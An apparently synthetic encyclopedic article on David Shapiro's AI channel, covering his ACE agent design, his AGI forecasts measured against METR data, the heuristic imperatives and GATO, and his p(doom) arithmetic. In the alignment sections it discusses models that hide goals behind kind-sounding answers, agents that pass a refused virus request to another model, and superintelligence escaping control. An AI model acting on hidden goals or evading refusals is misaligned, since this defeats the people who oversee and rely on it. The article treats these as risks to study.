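# David Shapiro's YouTube Channel on AI and Its Influence

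## How the channel grew, stopped and resumed

David Shapiro is an American writer and video maker who worked as an IT automation engineer before turning to artificial intelligence full time. His YouTube channel became a popular source of AI tutorials, news and speculation between 2022 and 2025. Three terms recur in almost everything he has published there. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, though writers set the threshold differently. Superintelligence (ASI) means AI far more capable than people at nearly all such work. Alignment is the task of making AI systems pursue goals that people intend or would endorse.

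### From IT automation to AI tutorials

beSpacific, a blog on law and technology research, reproduced Shapiro's description of himself alongside one of his videos. He had studied and tinkered with AI on and off since 2009, he wrote, while earning his living from large-scale IT infrastructure, virtualization (running many simulated computers on one physical machine) and automation. He left that job in early 2023 to work on AI full time.

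The change of direction had begun some years before. In *David Shapiro on Post-Labor Economics*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show podcast, he traced it to the 2019 release of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. He believed then that AI would probably kill everyone unless enough capable people worked on preventing it, a belief he now calls naive, and he began to experiment with GPT-2 and its successor GPT-3. In *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, an April 2025 article in his newsletter, Shapiro wrote that AI safety, the effort to keep AI from doing serious harm, was "the entire reason I started my YouTube channel". The claim helped his argument there by letting him attack the AI safety movement as a former member, but it does fit his early work, which included a book on how to build an AI that would grow more benevolent over time.

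The early videos mostly taught practical skills, and fine-tuning was a regular topic. A language model first learns to predict what comes next in a vast body of text. Fine-tuning continues that training on a much smaller set of examples, perhaps a few hundred questions, each paired with the kind of answer the developer wants. This adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its answers become more like the examples. A hobbyist could get a specialised model this way without paying to train one from scratch.

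A fine-tuned model still retained nothing between exchanges, and the original GPT-3 could handle only about 1,500 words at a time, including both the prompt and the answer. Cognitive architectures, the channel's other regular subject, addressed these limits. A cognitive architecture is a program built around a language model to give it memory and planning. In a simple version, the program saves past exchanges in a database, searches them for anything relevant to the current request, adds the results to the prompt, asks the model for a plan, and then calls the model again for each step. Shapiro wrote three books on such designs, which he shared free on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and also sold as paperbacks.

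*Conceptual Framework for Autonomous Cognitive Entities* (Shapiro, Li and colleagues, 2023), released in October 2023, is the fullest statement of these ideas. Shapiro and his three co-authors all gave the Human-AI Empowerment Lab at Clemson University as their affiliation. The paper describes ACE, a design that divides an autonomous agent into six layers. The top layer, called Aspirational, holds a written constitution with three parts: a few universal moral goals that Shapiro calls heuristic imperatives, a secondary framework such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and a mission. For a medical agent, one of the paper's running examples, the mission is to achieve the best possible health outcome for the patient. The second layer adapts the mission to the agent's setting, so an agent in an American hospital gets a different strategy from one in a rural triage centre.

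Memory enters at the third layer, the Agent Model, which tracks what the agent can and cannot do. Shapiro and his co-authors divide this memory into episodic memory, a chronological record of the agent's own experience that may be as simple as a log file, and declarative memory, which is outside knowledge such as documentation. The fourth layer plans by writing a project roadmap with tasks, resources, risks and tests for success. The fifth layer picks the next task. It also keeps a running ratio of successes to failures, called "frustration" in the paper, and a bad ratio prompts the agent to change its approach or move to another task. The sixth layer acts, by running code or moving a robot, and reports success or failure to the layers above.

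The design reflects Shapiro's background as an infrastructure engineer. He and his colleagues took the layering from the OSI model, a standard scheme for dividing up computer networking, and the strict ordering of permissions from cybersecurity. Commands travel down the stack and information travels up. The top layer can observe all the others but sends instructions only to the layer directly beneath it. The paper also departs somewhat from the fine-tuning lessons, because Shapiro and his colleagues preferred to keep an agent's values in plain text. They argued that people can read a text and many different models can follow it, whereas training values into a model may leave it with goals that its trainers did not intend.

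The ACE paper is a blueprint, and it leaves to later research whether the design improves on earlier agent designs. ACE depends heavily on the language model in the top layer, which has to interpret the constitution soundly and receive accurate reports from the layers below. The paper suggests having a group of models make the judgments in that layer, to guard against the errors of any one model. The design probably appealed to the channel's audience because a programmer with access to a language model could start to build it.

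### The size of the audience

The channel had 100,000 subscribers by late November 2023, about a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and more than 170,000 by April 2025. It gained at least 70,000 subscribers in those sixteen or seventeen months, or a little over 4,000 a month. Shapiro announced his departure from AI during this period, but two counts so far apart cannot show whether the departure slowed the growth, or whether most of the new subscribers arrived in a few bursts around major AI news.

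A subscriber count is also a weak measure of attention. Some subscribers no longer watch, and many regular viewers never subscribe because YouTube recommends the videos to them anyway. The count doesn't show how long people watched or whether they believed what they heard. It also excludes audiences elsewhere. By March 2025 a fan account was republishing the videos as a podcast, available on Audible and other platforms.

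Reletter's directory entry, *David Shapiro's Substack*, listed 306 issues of his newsletter by mid-2026 and put the number of paying subscribers in the hundreds. Even the top of that range would be less than 1% of his YouTube following a year earlier. This ratio is only a rough guide to how many casual followers become committed ones, because the overlap between the two groups is unknown and a free newsletter gives readers little reason to pay.

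### The departure of October 2024

Shapiro uploaded a four-minute video called "I'm quitting AI" on 4 October 2024. The date comes from Video Highlight's *David Shapiro*, a page on a site that summarizes YouTube videos. Nothing in his preceding uploads suggested that he was losing interest. On 26 September he had claimed in a video title that all the evidence pointed to an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability as AI improves itself, and on 2 October he had posted a video about the mistakes companies make when they adopt AI. He had also forecast AGI for September 2024, as Future Tech Stories' *David Shapiro Was Talking AGI in September 2024 and Now Transformative AI* noted in July 2024.

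The break was short. On 10 November, 37 days after the announcement, he uploaded "A Post-Labor Economics Manifesto", about an economy in which machines do most paid work. Whether that counts as a return to AI depends on how one classes the subject. He had clearly returned by 19 January 2025 at the latest, when he uploaded "Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) is imminent". Video Highlight lists only some of his uploads, so he may well have posted an AI video before either date.

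His newsletter hardly paused. Personal Learnings' *David Shapiro*, a reader's dated index of the articles, lists one from 31 October, less than four weeks after the video, about how AI agents might establish trust in one another. Another, from 7 November, was about an experiment in which he had the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT examine their own self-awareness. The newsletter published the manifesto on 9 November, a day before the video version, and a long article on the nature of artificial minds on 28 November.

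In between, he wrote a lot about other subjects. One section of the newsletter, Shapiro's *Epistemic Tribes*, lists seven articles from November 2024, on topics such as the American election, psychedelics and the art of disagreement. On 30 December he published an article whose title began "ASI is coming, work is leaving". He opened it by saying that the mood had shifted since OpenAI unveiled o3, a model built to reason at length before it answers. The January videos followed within three weeks, so o3 is a plausible reason for his full return, though he may have had others.

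So the announcement marked a pause of somewhere between five and fifteen weeks in one kind of video. In late 2024, during the pause, he continued to write publicly about AI elsewhere.

### Three explanations

According to Video Highlight's *I'm quitting AI*, Shapiro said in the video that working in AI had come to feel pointless and out of line with his real interests. He had felt much the same when he left his corporate job in early 2023. He said that plenty of capable people were now working on the problems of AI, and that he trusted them to solve what remained. He planned to devote himself to writing. He considered deleting the channel but did not plan to leave YouTube, where he had a second channel about writing.

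Shapiro gave a harsher account six months later, in the April 2025 article. He wrote that he had run his own alignment experiments and found it easy to give a model whatever values he chose. He said that when he then pressed people in the AI safety movement for data or testable theories, they had none and bullied him for dissenting. He described the movement as a "cultish status game". The article explained why he had left AI safety, which is narrower than leaving AI. He had already broken with the movement's aims in August 2024, before the video, when he declared himself an accelerationist, someone who wants AI to develop faster.

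On The Jim Rutt Show later in 2025, he combined elements of both. He said that the field had filled up with people who had no education or experience that qualified them to discuss AI safety, and that universities, governments and the leading AI companies had begun to take the matter seriously enough that he had nothing left to add. He said he then spent about a year working out what to do next and settled on post-labor economics.

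All three accounts are compatible with one motive, that he no longer thought his contribution made a difference, but they differ in how they describe the people he was leaving behind. In October 2024 he described them as capable people he trusted. By the following year he had divided them into serious institutions, which he thought did not need him, and an amateur movement that he held in contempt. He could have held all these views at once, but the contempt is missing from the summary of the video and prominent in his later statements, made when he was in open dispute with the movement. The video is the better evidence of what he wanted to tell his audience at the time.

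The year of searching is harder to reconcile with the dates. He had published an article on economic agency, a central idea of post-labor economics, on 1 January 2024, and the manifesto came out five weeks after he quit. He told Rutt in the same answer that he had been refining the idea for a couple of years and had decided only in 2025 to make it his next major project. The year makes most sense as the time he took to commit to a subject he already had.

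### The resumed channel and its incentives

By early 2025, commentary had replaced the tutorials. A second dated list from Video Highlight, also titled *David Shapiro*, shows ten videos between 19 January and 3 March, and judging by their titles, none was a tutorial. Some covered news, such as "DeepSeek R1 just caught up with OpenAI's o1" (21 January), about a Chinese company's new reasoning model, and a 21 February video about Majorana 1, a quantum computing chip from Microsoft. Others speculated about society, including "9 Things That AI and Robotics Will Destroy Forever!" (15 February) and "The Last 7 Years of Human Work" (18 February).

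Forecasts appeared in both kinds of video. Eight days after the DeepSeek news item, Shapiro based "Why Every Phone Will Have AGI by 2026" on the same model, and the Majorana video included predictions for 2050. A viewer who came for the news would also have encountered many forecasts, under confidently worded titles.

Shapiro knew that alarm attracts attention, and in March 2025 he published figures on it in "If you're angry and scared it's your own fault", an article comparing pieces from his newsletter. His most successful article on post-labor economics had drawn 56 likes and 7,500 views, while a gloomy one had drawn about 200 likes and 14,000 views. He had written the gloomy material partly as a test, according to the summary in Personal Learnings, and he concluded that his readers were prone to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good.

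The gloomy article got about 14 likes per thousand views and the post-labor one about 7, so the gap in likes was not only due to more people opening the gloomy piece. But comparing two articles cannot separate the effect of tone from other differences, such as the headline, the subject, the week of publication, or a link from someone with a large following. Shapiro also picked the pair himself, after he knew the results.

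A longer run of articles, listed from March to July 2025 in another section of the newsletter, Shapiro's *Economic Agency*, gives his observation some support. "Prepare to become totally irrelevant" had 170 likes and "The 'Great Dislocation' will be more painful than anyone realizes" had 110, while the articles that set out post-labor economics by name had between 21 and 53. The "Great Dislocation" article also deals with job loss, the central concern of post-labor economics, but under a darker title. Yet a piece billed as five personal nightmares about AI hitting a wall got only 25 likes. It was an audio or video post, a format that did poorly throughout the list, so gloom alone was evidently not enough to attract many likes.

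Subject matter, as well as tone, seems to have affected how many likes Shapiro's articles received. His seven articles of November 2024 on politics, philosophy and psychedelics received between 19 and 39 likes each. On 2 December, six days after the last of them, he published a guide for people newly alarmed by AI, which received 72. His article of 30 December on superintelligence received 95. Growth cannot explain the jump, because a newsletter's readership does not triple in six days. Shapiro had said he was finished with AI, and these numbers were a reason to return to it. They do not show that he returned because of them, and he kept publishing his less popular economic articles through the summer of 2025.

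In April 2025, Shapiro wrote that "Fame becomes its own lure", counting himself among those who had gone viral by saying that AI might kill everyone. These figures all come from Substack, where many readers subscribe by email. YouTube shows videos to strangers and ranks them partly by how long people watch, so the same preference might be stronger or weaker there.

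## Predictions of AGI and how they turned out

In 2023 Shapiro forecast that AGI would arrive within eighteen months, by September 2024, which implies a starting date of about March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. According to Dylan Curious's newsletter issue *Experts Predict AI Singularity Months Away!* (2023), he based the forecast on a Morgan Stanley report. His date was the earliest of the predictions collected in that issue. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, expected AGI in two to three years; Alan D. Thompson, who runs a public countdown to AGI, in June 2026; and OpenAI's Sam Altman in ten to twenty years.

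The newsletter gave no definition with Shapiro's figure, so the forecast is hard to score exactly, but it was wrong under every common definition of AGI. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures their ability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) put the horizon at about an hour in March 2025, six months after Shapiro's deadline. Most of the tasks involve software, one of AI's strongest fields. A system that fails half of its one-hour tasks in that field cannot do the full range of human cognitive work.

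In July 2024, two months before the forecast came due, Brian Wang, who writes the technology blog NextBigFuture, criticised Shapiro, saying he had overhyped AGI and was now overcorrecting. Shapiro had begun to talk instead about "transformative AI", which writers usually define by AI's effect on the economy rather than by whether it matches human abilities. Wang was right about the hype, but the overcorrection, if it was one, did not last. On 2 September 2024 Shapiro uploaded "From AGI to ASI? 45% say it'll take YEARS!", according to My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Artificial Intelligence Masterclass*, and two days later he uploaded a video about the approaching singularity. That month, *AGI is almost here what comes next* (2024), a post on a technology blog, recommended him as someone who thought AGI was very close.

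### From an OpenAI slowdown to imminent superintelligence

On 13 September 2024, the day after OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview, Shapiro published an article arguing that the company was slowing down. According to a summary by Personal Learnings, he dismissed the model as three-year-old techniques at about 100 times the cost. The main technique was chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. He concluded that OpenAI had run out of real breakthroughs and was turning from a research lab into a productivity company.

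Eleven days later he wrote that AI as a whole showed no diminishing returns. He relied on figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, showing that computing power, cost, data and electricity use all doubled in less than a year. The two articles are compatible, since one company can stall while its field advances. But the case against OpenAI soon failed, and Shapiro himself made much of the argument for rejecting it.

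On 17 January 2025 he announced that AI had reached "escape velocity" towards superintelligence. He argued that models could improve in a loop. A model gives better answers when it thinks for longer, and developers can train a new model on those answers, a method called distillation. The new model can then produce answers of that quality quickly, and reach better ones by thinking for longer. Four months earlier he had dismissed the technique of having models think for longer, but he now treated o3, OpenAI's next model to use it, as evidence of rapid progress.

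Shapiro estimated the IQ of the models of the day at 130 and of o3 at about 145, and predicted that later models would reach 160 to 185 within a few years. These numbers are difficult to interpret, because IQ ranks a person against other people and a model's abilities are far more uneven than a person's. The next day he gave a definition that is easier to test: superintelligence exists when human intelligence no longer limits any scientific or economic activity. By that standard, superintelligence was not imminent in January 2025. Decrypt (October 2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* that Google DeepMind still needed people to steer or contribute to about 88% of its code changes.

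His other forecasts from those weeks are hard to reconcile. On 29 January he promised AGI on every phone by 2026, and on 27 February he described superintelligence as a "cosmic mind" that would arrive by 2045. He may have meant two different things, but a viewer who had just heard that superintelligence was imminent would have had trouble telling. On 1 February, four months after his own AGI deadline had passed, he called every AI prediction "Too Conservative (even mine)" in the title of a new video, as listed by Video Highlight.

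### Superhuman coders in 2025

In April 2025 Shapiro forecast that superhuman coders would arrive that year. Shapiro (2026) later wrote that coding had "hit a psychological threshold" and pointed out that AI was writing nearly all the code at the leading laboratories. That is a large change, but the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of superhuman skill, because engineers may still choose what to build, divide up the work and check the result.

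METR's tests measure skill more directly. In November 2026, it found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested on coding and optimisation tasks. If "superhuman" means better than a skilled professional on a well-defined task, Shapiro was early by about a year, possibly less, since the models may have reached that level some months before METR reported it.

*Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes an earlier METR study of SWE-bench, a test in which AI models fix bugs in real software projects. Project maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automated tests, because the code broke local conventions, damaged something else or didn't fix the bug. The reviewer fairly adds that human programmers also rarely get everything accepted on the first attempt.

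Full automation of coding is an even harder milestone. In December 2025, as Shapiro's deadline was running out, a forecasting group known for short timelines revised its model. The group was behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that had appeared that April. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) placed full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the forecasters now expected less help from partly automated research along the way.

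### Tasks of 850 hours by mid-2027

Shapiro based his most precise forecast on a trend he fitted to METR's data in *Cognitive Hyper-Abundance is Coming* (2025), his response to some users' disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. In September, he predicted in *AI Slow vs. Fast Takeoff, Defined* that models would succeed half the time on tasks of more than 850 hours by mid-2027, and on tasks of nearly 60,000 hours by mid-2028. At 2,000 working hours a year, those tasks would take one person about five months and thirty years, respectively.

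Under ordinary exponential growth, the time horizon doubles at a fixed interval. Shapiro argued that a super-exponential curve, in which the interval itself keeps shrinking, fitted the data markedly better. With *h* for the horizon and *t* for time, his curve has the form

log *h* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*²

where a positive *c* makes the growth speed up. Such a curve can follow past data closely and still mislead, because the squared term has little effect over a short record and comes to dominate a long projection. Between his two forecast dates the horizon would have to double about every two months. Shapiro made the fit with the help of GPT-5 Pro, and the summary in Personal Learnings notes that the AI models themselves flagged the projection as physically implausible.

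In November 2026 METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would reach 850 hours after about five doublings, or 18 months, around May 2028. That is close to a year late. The horizon would be roughly 110 hours in mid-2027 and would not reach 60,000 hours until early 2030. To meet Shapiro's first date, it would have to double about every six weeks from November 2026 onward.

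Shapiro's curve already seems too high. A curve of the same form drawn through METR's one hour in March 2025 and his two forecast points reaches nearly 100 hours in November 2026, more than three times METR's figure of 27. This is only a rough test, because METR took its latest measurement on new tasks that are harder than the ones he used, and his deadline has not passed. Growth does appear to have sped up, as he predicted, though much less than he expected. The rise from one hour to 27 took about 20 months, an average of 4.2 months per doubling, and the current rate is 3.6 months.

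The answer also depends on the kind of task and the reliability required. One model with a horizon of 14 hours at 50% success managed only about an hour at 80%, according to the discussion under *METR's 14h 50% horizon impacts the economy more than ASI*. For large software jobs whose results are easy to check, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives estimates of up to several years of human work, with a much lower figure at 90% reliability. Models may already have passed 850 hours on such tasks.

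Others besides Shapiro expect the pace to quicken. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* gives a best guess of about ten years of work, or roughly 20,000 hours, by the end of 2028. That is a third of Shapiro's forecast for mid-2028, but well above the roughly 3,500 hours that a steady doubling every 3.6 months would give. It also states that a one-year horizon would very likely not be enough to automate AI research, which is a reason not to equate an 850-hour horizon with AGI.

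### Two forecasts in one week

In an article on January 23, 2026, Shapiro wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, was six months away. But in another article six days later, he wrote that AI was slowing down. He blamed shortages of electricity and memory chips, along with insurers' refusal to cover AI, and expected a "digestion phase" from 2026 to 2028 before progress picked up again.

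METR's doubling time is strong evidence against a slowdown in what the models can do. The self-improvement forecast did better. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the gain to AI's help with the research. But Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up of its own. In 2025 Shapiro coined the term "Fully Autonomous Recursive Self Improvement" for a stronger version of self-improvement. A laboratory where people still steer most of the code changes has not reached it.

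### A billion robots

Shapiro has predicted slower change in the economy. In April 2025, he expected superhuman coders within the year but estimated that machines would need 30 to 50 years to replace human labour completely. He based the estimate on how long it would take to build a billion humanoid robots.

The arithmetic supports him under modest assumptions. Suppose that factories build *P* robots in the first year, that output doubles every *D* years, and that no robot wears out. After *T* years the total is

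(*D* / ln 2) × *P* × (2^(*T*/*D*) − 1)

With a start of 10,000 robots a year and a doubling every three years, the total reaches a billion after about 43.5 years. To get there in 20 years at the same growth rate, factories would have to start at 2.3 million a year. The result depends heavily on both the growth rate and the starting point:

| First-year output | Doubling every year | Every two years | Every three years |
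|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 16 years | 30 years | 43.5 years |
| 100,000 | 13 years | 23.5 years | 33.5 years |
| 1,000,000 | 9 years | 17 years | 23.5 years |

If the number of robots doubles every three years, starting with ten times as many saves ten years. Shortening the doubling time from three years to two saves more than thirteen years from the lowest starting number, but only six or seven from the highest. Shapiro's range therefore assumes that robot production will grow at the pace of heavy industry rather than software. Even the slower path would require factories to build about 206 million robots in its last year, roughly twice the number of motor vehicles the world now builds annually.

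A billion robots are needed only for physical work, however. Later in April 2025, Shapiro described "KVM jobs", which are done entirely with a keyboard, video screen and mouse, and predicted that AI would take about seven years to spread through them. This partly explains the title of his February 2025 video, "The Last 7 Years of Human Work", though the title did not exclude physical work.

In an article of 31 May 2026, Shapiro answered a viral post about "the last 300 days of work" by describing the delay between AI being able to do a job and companies using it. He divided the process into three steps. AI first becomes technically capable of a job, then executives decide to buy it, and then someone has to build it into a product that fits the company. Legal departments, personnel departments and cautious managers slow the later steps.

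Shapiro's forecast of AGI by September 2024 was wrong about capability, so faster adoption would not have made it correct. His forecast of AGI on every phone by 2026 was wrong about capability and also assumed almost instant distribution. His more cautious forecasts about jobs and robots cannot be checked until the 2030s or later, so his judgement about adoption is better reasoned than his judgement about capability but not yet proven.

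### Beside other forecasters

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is a useful comparison because his forecast has hardly changed. EDRM's *Shane Legg's Vision* (2023) reported that he thought AGI likely by 2028. He named the missing pieces, such as episodic memory, and said he saw no "big blockers" to supplying them. On 25 November 2026 he gave "Minimal AGI" a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). By "minimal" he means a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, but not necessarily what exceptional people achieve. More than two years after Shapiro's deadline, Legg was still forecasting even this lower threshold.

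Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, sets a higher bar for AGI. He requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. In May 2023 he told a conference that AGI might be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" (Fortune, 2023). By October 2026 he expected it within two to three years (*'It's Soon'*, The Free Press Journal, October 2026), well inside the range he first gave.

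In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) about a more demanding milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming the milestone is reached this century. Much of the gap between these dates and Legg's comes from including every such occupation, since falling short in just one is enough to delay the milestone.

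Others also changed their minds about AI during this period. The podcast host Rob Wiblin recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession" two months later. Wiblin had recorded a video on why experts' timelines had lengthened, but opinion shifted back before he could publish it. Legg and Hassabis changed their forecasts much less in response to the same news, partly because they had given ranges or probabilities, which can still hold after a quarter of unusually fast or slow progress. Shapiro usually gave a single date or said AGI was "imminent", so each new model seemed to require a new forecast.

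## What the channel taught about AI alignment

Shapiro started from the same premises as the AI safety advocates he later attacked. In his book *Benevolent by Design*, he wrote that superintelligence was coming very soon, that people would not be able to control it, and that this would endanger humanity. He proposed giving AI values good enough that control would not matter. He wanted these values to create a "stable attractor state", a condition that a system settles into and returns to after a disturbance.

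### Three goals in balance

The values became the heuristic imperatives, which the ACE design places in its top layer: reduce suffering, increase prosperity and increase understanding in the universe. GATO Framework's *Heuristic Imperatives*, a page from a volunteer project built around Shapiro's ideas, defines each broadly. Suffering includes the pain and distress of animals as well as people. Prosperity means well-being, flourishing and economic growth for all life forms. Understanding means knowledge and wisdom, in AI systems as well as in living things. An AI should pursue all three at once and balance them, much as people balance their own needs.

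A developer can give a model these goals by fine-tuning it on answers that take all three into account, or by writing them into the instructions the model reads before each task, as ACE does. Either way, the model should evaluate a proposed action against all three goals, so that an extreme way of meeting one conflicts with the other two.

Suppose an AI considers sedating everyone on Earth. If reducing suffering were its only goal, the plan would be close to perfect. But sedated people do not flourish or learn anything, so the plan conflicts with the other two goals, prosperity and understanding. Whether the AI rejects it depends on how it combines the three. If it scores the plan at +10 for suffering, −4 for prosperity and −4 for understanding, the total is +2 and it accepts the plan. If it rejects any plan that sets back even one goal, it rejects sedation, but also almost every large building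 project, because some workers will get hurt. It could also require a minimum level of each goal, but then someone has to choose the levels.

The phrase "in the universe" is also a problem because it doesn't specify who must prosper or understand. An AI could sedate humanity, hand science over to machines, and still increase total understanding.

Critics can object that the goals are vaguely worded and that no rule settles the trade-offs between them. Shapiro answers that the goals should be in tension. According to Personal Learnings, he was still recommending them for autonomous agents in February 2026, as values to hold in tension. People manage with vague and conflicting values, but they live under laws and among others of roughly equal power who can object. A superintelligence might settle the trade-offs without either check.

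A more basic objection is that stating a goal does not make a model adopt it. A model may learn to write benevolent-sounding reasoning that has little influence on what it does. Shapiro replied with evidence from his own alignment experiments and a test: "Ask Claude and ChatGPT if it cares about human life. It does." In August 2024 he had published a long conversation with Claude to support his claim that its developer, Anthropic, had effectively solved alignment. But a model that was hiding other goals or merely imitating kind people would give the same answers. The ACE paper favors written values, but this doesn't avoid the problem either, since a model's training determines whether it follows the text.

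### GATO's layers

In 2023 Shapiro and a group of volunteers built a larger plan, called the Global Alignment Taxonomy Omnibus (GATO), around the imperatives. Three of its layers are technical: the model, which should have good values; the agent, which is the kind of program that ACE describes; and the network, where many agents interact.

The network needs its own layer because well-behaved agents can still do harm together. If one model refuses to help write a computer virus, an agent can send the request to another model that will comply. Shapiro returned to this problem in February 2026, prompted by Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. He recommended two practices from computer security, checking every request instead of trusting any agent by default and giving each agent access only to what its role requires. He also wanted reputations and incentives that would make cooperation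 each agent's best choice. These measures are probably the most useful part of GATO because they limit the damage an agent can do, regardless of its values.

The original plan had seven layers and went well beyond engineering. GATO Framework's *AI Coordination Strategy* extends it to corporate policies and international agreements. GATO Framework also describes independent local groups, called "GATO Cells", that would work towards a global consensus. The volunteers' website mostly contains explanations and recruiting material, and its page on the imperatives is marked as a work in progress. The upper layers needed companies and governments, which a volunteer network had little power to bring in.

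### From rogue machines to a race

In June 2023 Shapiro was already warning about what he called a terminal race condition, in which competition pushes companies or states to trade safety for speed. The logic can be shown with a simple game in which two laboratories each choose whether to test a model thoroughly or rush it out. If both test, each gets 3 points. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both rush, each gets 1. Each laboratory scores one point more by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush, even though both would score higher if both tested.

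Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium, because neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 317*, Shapiro used this concept to explain that America, China and Russia innovate by default because if one country holds back, another will go ahead.

By July 2024, Shapiro's main concern had shifted from rogue AI to the AI race. He wrote that AI itself was relatively easy to align and that the danger came from people competing with one another. He considered bioweapons the greatest threat to human survival.

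An enforceable agreement can change the payoffs in such a game, and supporters of a pause in AI development wanted one. Shapiro thought such an agreement was impossible. In his case for accelerationism, published on 19 August 2024, he argued that China would not stop building up its underlying capacity and that America would not give up its lead. He proposed maximising the hours of AI research done each day. He also made a moral case against delay, arguing that AI could relieve suffering and help the world avoid climate tipping points.

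Even if a pause is impossible, it doesn't follow that developing AI faster is safer. That conclusion depends on Shapiro's July claim that models are easy to align. If they are hard to align, faster development leaves less time to learn how.

His accelerationism also had limits. In September 2024 he listed developments that would justify a pause, including the use of AI to design bioweapons and a spike in unemployment caused by AI. He suggested treaties and monitoring bodies modelled on the Outer Space Treaty. In February 2025 he argued from five assumptions that America's best strategy was aggressive development combined with radical transparency. The first assumption, which supporters of a pause dispute, was that nobody can slow AI down.

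### A 12.7% chance of doom

Two days after making the case for accelerationism, Shapiro (2024), in *My P(DOOM) is now 12.70%*, revised his estimate of the probability that AI would wipe out humanity. It had been about 30%. He now divided the disaster into four conditions, polled his audience on each, and multiplied the results. He also gave his own figures:

| Condition | Audience polls | Shapiro's own figure |
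|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives within ten years | 65% | 40% |
| It is agentic, meaning that it pursues its own goals | 70.25% | 20% |
| People cannot control it | 68.25% | 80% |
| It is hostile to human existence | 40.75% | 30% |
| All four | 12.70% | 1.92% |

Shapiro adopted the audience's result as his official estimate, saying that general human consensus mattered more than his own beliefs. When he had simply asked viewers about the danger, their average answer was 37.5%. He attributed the difference to emotion, arguing that gut reactions overstate the risk and that examining each step lowers the estimate.

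Multiplying the probabilities would lower the total anyway. Four steps at 60% each give 13%, four at 80% give 41%, and four at 90% give 66%. Adding a fifth step at 80% to the audience's figures would lower the total to about 10%, even if nobody had become more optimistic. Shapiro calculated the 80% case himself and found it reassuring that the answer was "only about 41%", though earlier in the same article he had called any risk above one in three unacceptable.

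The steps also depend on one another. With *S*, *A*, *U* and *H* for the four conditions, the correct product is

P(*S*) × P(*A* given *S*) × P(*U* given *S* and *A*) × P(*H* given *S*, *A* and *U*)

Each probability has to be the chance that a condition holds given that the earlier ones do. Shapiro's 80% for loss of control meets this requirement because he specified that it applied only if superintelligence came quickly and was fully agentic. The audience answered separate polls, and averaging those before multiplying can badly distort the result. If four of ten viewers were certain that all four conditions would hold and the other six were certain that none would, every poll would average 40% and the product would be under 3%, even though the average viewer's probability of doom would be 40%. Some of the gap between 37.5% and 12.7% may come from this distortion.

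The polls were weak evidence. The respondents followed Shapiro's channel and chose to vote, and he converted their multiple-choice answers into percentages by assigning values such as 75% or 25% to each option. Results given to two decimal places therefore look more precise than they are. Shapiro acknowledged the selection bias and the importance of wording, and he hoped universities would repeat the exercise with experts.

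The model also leaves out several routes to catastrophe. Shapiro assigned no risk to superintelligence that arrives after ten years, arguing that nobody can reason about machines so far off. If late superintelligence were as dangerous as early superintelligence, the estimated risk of catastrophe would be 19.5% with the audience's figures and 4.8% with his own. He also excluded malicious people, though he had named bioweapons as the top threat a month earlier. He counted only deliberate hostility from AI, but in April 2025 he wrote that an AI merely indifferent to people would probably kill them too, much as people treat ants.

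The result seems in line with other public estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the chance of extinction at 10–20%, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These numbers measure different outcomes, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Even one person's figures can vary widely. *The Problem*, a document calling for strong government action against dangerous AI, quotes Hinton calling 10% within twenty years reasonable, but also quotes him putting the risk above 50%.

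### The reply to AI 2027

Shapiro's dispute with safety advocates had become personal by then. On 24 August 2024 he published a nine-point guide to better debate, which advised people to use data and state the strongest version of their opponents' case. Ten days later he used a list of ten criteria to compare the advocates to a doomsday cult.

His reply to AI 2027 in April 2025 combined argument with similar attacks. He summarised the scenario as a prediction that superintelligence would take over by 2027 unless people paused for four months. This left out much of the scenario, which Vitalik Buterin (2025) described in *My response to AI 2027* as having two endings by 2030, one close to utopia and the other annihilation. *AI 2027 Thoughts*, a commentary sceptical of the scenario's speed, credits the scenario's forecasters with a suitably wide range for the arrival of superintelligence, from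 three months to after 2100.

Shapiro rejected three premises that he found in the scenario, while conceding that it never stated the first two. One was that faster AI is automatically more dangerous. He answered that two years of rapid progress had shown no sign of this, and that "nothing bad happened" after the 2023 campaign for a six-month pause failed. But the campaigners mainly feared systems much more capable than those of 2025, so those two years were only weak evidence against them.

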